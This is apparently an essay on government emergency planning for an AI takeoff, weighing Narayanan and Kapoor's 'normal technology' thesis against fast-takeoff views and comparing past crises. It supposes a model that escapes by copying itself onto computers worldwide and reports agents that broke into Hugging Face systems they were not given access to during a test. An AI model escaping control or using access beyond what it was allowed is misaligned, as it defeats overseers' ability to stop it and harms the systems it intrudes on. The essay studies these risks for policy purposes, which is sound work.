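If AI trading or payment systems brought down banks in several countries, the emergency could meet most of the four conditions. Central banks have legal powers and experienced staff, and they talk to one another constantly. Chatham House suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to such shocks. Central banks would be weakest at identifying the cause, since they could see which banks were short of money but might not know why the software had failed.

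A model that had copied itself onto computers around the world would look more like COVID-19. The harm might be widespread, but one developer in one country would probably be to blame, and rivals could suspect that the escape was deliberate. Nobody can read a model's weights to find out what it will do next. The network of government AI safety institutes does research and testing and could provide technical advice, but it has no power to order a shutdown. In the United States, it isn't clear which agency would be in charge.

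A takeoff in which no AI escapes would meet the conditions least well. The country with the leading model might expect to gain from it while others feared falling permanently behind, whereas no major government expected to gain an advantage from the 2008 financial crisis.

The prospects for cooperation depend heavily on what the AI system damages. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly say that governments may find it easier to coordinate responses to narrow crises, in sectors such as finance and healthcare, than to broad disruption. Preparing joint investigations would help, since governments that agree on the cause have less reason to accuse one another.

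Governments could also draft agreements before they are willing to sign them. In 2016 countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases that warm the climate, partly because a draft had been ready for years. But those negotiators knew which chemicals they wanted to restrict, whereas an AI agreement drafted today might refer to measures of capability that a takeoff soon makes obsolete. The draft could put those measures in an annex for technical experts to update.

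### The case that AI is a normal technology

The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) begins with the question of whether AI will transform society so completely that comparisons with past technologies fail. Its guest, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, is the best-known defender of those comparisons. He and Sayash Kapoor argue for them in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

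"AI as Normal Technology" counts even electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. The paper distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and people changing how they work to use them. Different things limit how fast each stage can go. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around it. The delay can be longer where mistakes are dangerous. One AI tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

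Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff for two reasons. They expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when improvement becomes self-sustaining. They also argue that even very fast progress in the laboratory would not cause equally fast change outside it, because AI's benefits and risks come mostly from its use.

"AI as Normal Technology" especially warns against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who may have powerful AI. If only a few companies may build such models, much of the economy will depend on the same ones, and an attacker who finds a flaw can use it everywhere. The paper compares this with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. It favors resilience, which means preparing hospitals, power grids and other targets to withstand an attack from any source.

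The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists three marks of an extraordinary measure: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the usual process of government. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the case for it should be.

The Commerce Department based its June licence for Mythos 5 on what foreign intelligence services might do. The licence burdened the developer and its customers, and no other agency had reviewed it. Approved organisations could not use the model again until late June, and some of them presumably wanted it to find flaws in their own systems. This is the kind of harm Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. It was small because the measure lasted only weeks, which is a good argument for giving emergency orders an expiry date.

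They write that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk, meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate its probability. They object only to that calculation, not to learning from history. Someone can learn from past fires how to build an escape route without knowing the chance of the next fire.

### What 2026 did to the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. In summer 2026 the best bots tied with professional forecasters in a contest. A tie does not refute the prediction, and the contest covered more than geopolitics, but the prediction now looks much less likely to hold.

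The July break-in is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued that an AI system would have to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone gave it access to consequential ones. During a test, the agents broke into Hugging Face systems that nobody had given them access to. An organisation's slow habits do not hold back software that breaks in, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept in the case of human attackers.

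The evidence on cyberattacks is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor expected better tools for finding flaws to help defenders, and in 2026 companies did use Mythos to find a great many. But engineers could not repair them fast enough, and hurried repairs seem to have caused some of the November outages. Institutions were the bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but here they slowed down the defence. Still, no AI-driven attack has yet caused a disaster on the scale people feared in April, so ordinary defences have done better than the most alarming forecasts implied.

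Their view of research has held up better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but METR estimated that its models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two figures use different baselines, but the gap fits Narayanan's argument in September that handing tasks to AI does not bring an equal amount of progress. He pointed out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but these companies still need engineers and release products only moderately faster.

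Narayanan has also made the thesis more conditional. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that improves itself. In September he wrote that people could lose their ability to control AI if the whole process of building a better model ran without them, and that this automation was more important and tractable to regulate than the computing power used in training.

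An AI takeoff emergency is close to the case he sets aside, so the thesis is mainly a reason to think such emergencies unlikely and offers much less guidance on what to do in one. There is quite a lot of middle ground on emergency planning between the normal-technology view and that of *AI 2027*, although Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, doubt that there is much in general. Their essay recommends early-warning systems, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government whatever AI turns out to be. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were calling institutions an important source of stability, but one that needed serious reform.

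### The case that a takeoff breaks every precedent

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarises the opposing view in three claims: AI will probably automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. If all three are true, the decades that electricity took to spread are a poor guide to the speed of that change.

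The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, Narayanan and Kapoor can't conclude from this that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, since early COVID-19 infections also arrived a few at a time.

Three things were true of past crises that a takeoff could change. People were always the most capable actors involved, even against a clever opponent. The danger didn't become more intelligent while officials studied it. And enough people and institutions survived to investigate afterwards and do better next time. The third is perhaps the most important, because there would be no second attempt if the first serious loss of control were permanent. Governments learned about bank regulation from bank failures and about reactor safety from accidents. Wilkinson and colleagues think that binding international rules for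 AI may also have to wait for a crisis, though they want governments to prepare beforehand.

This is a strong reason to prevent such an event, and to learn as much as possible from smaller ones. Some old lessons would still apply, though. A minister in the first week of a takeoff would still need to know who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, and the model running there might be no better than a person at most things. The old lessons would become less useful as AI systems surpassed people, so they matter most in the early days, when officials can still change what happens.

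Not every AI emergency requires an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, questions whether debates about AI safety should centre on one. The attack on Hugging Face did not need one, and a larger attack of the same kind could force ministers to act within days even if AI progress slowed.

### Is only the combination new?

One compromise between the two positions would be that each of the five differences has a partial precedent and only the combination is new. Nobody had a plan when the Morris worm spread. BP knew far more about its well than the government did. Missiles and trading programs leave people only minutes or seconds to respond. The Conficker worm copied itself, and its creators changed it as defenders tried to stop it. Computers produced false warnings of nuclear attack in 1979 and 1983.

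The precedent for an AI adversary, the Conficker worm, is weaker than the other precedents because the worm could not plan without the people who wrote it. An adversary that could plan by itself would be new even if that were the only difference from past crises.

The combination also has partial precedents. WannaCry spread around the world within hours, private companies led the first response, and the health service had never rehearsed its plan locally. Lehman failed quickly, and officials did not know which other firms would fail with it because private firms held the relevant information.

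Problems that are manageable separately can be hard to manage together. If officials had an 80 per cent chance of coping with each of five independent problems, they would have only about a one-in-three chance of coping with all five. The real odds could be worse, because some of the differences from past crises remove the usual remedy for others.

| Difference | What governments have done about it | What that requires | What may take it away |
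|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Improvise and watch what works | Time and visible results | Speed, or an AI adversary that hides |
| Private knowledge | Recruit their own experts | Several weeks | Speed |
| Speed | Decide in advance and automate the first response | A good idea of what to expect | No precedent |
| AI adversary | Trace it and cut off what it uses | Knowledge of how it behaves | Private knowledge |
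| AI advisers | Check the advice against other evidence | Time and independent experts | Speed and private knowledge |

Speed weakens the lessons of past crises the most, because three of the five remedies take time. In the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, American officials took about five weeks to begin overseeing BP effectively. At AI's present pace, a model's time horizon grows by about a quarter in five weeks, so most of what new experts learned about it would still be useful. But if the horizon doubled every week, it would grow 32-fold in that time, and much of what they learned could be out of date.

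Rapid AI progress is more dangerous when knowledge of it is private. According to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, automated research could greatly speed up AI progress while most policymakers failed to notice, especially in the early stages. They would then have less time to respond than they thought, and that pressure would make them more likely to accept an AI adviser's answer without checking it. The adviser might even come from the developer doing the research.

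Other differences partly offset each other. AI advisers can read logs in minutes that would take a new team of experts weeks. If officials have good reason to trust these advisers, they can use them to respond faster and to learn more of what is privately held. When a few companies control the models and data centres, a government has more trouble finding out what is happening but can stop it more easily. Publishing a model's weights does the reverse, because anyone can then study the model but nobody can recall it.

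Fast progress can also work against an escaped model. The copies on rented computers would keep the abilities they had when they escaped, unless they found enough computing power to improve themselves. The developer's newer models would soon be more capable and could help find them. This advantage would take months to become large at the present pace, but might take weeks in a fast takeoff. The government would then depend on the developer of the escaped model for access to a stronger one.
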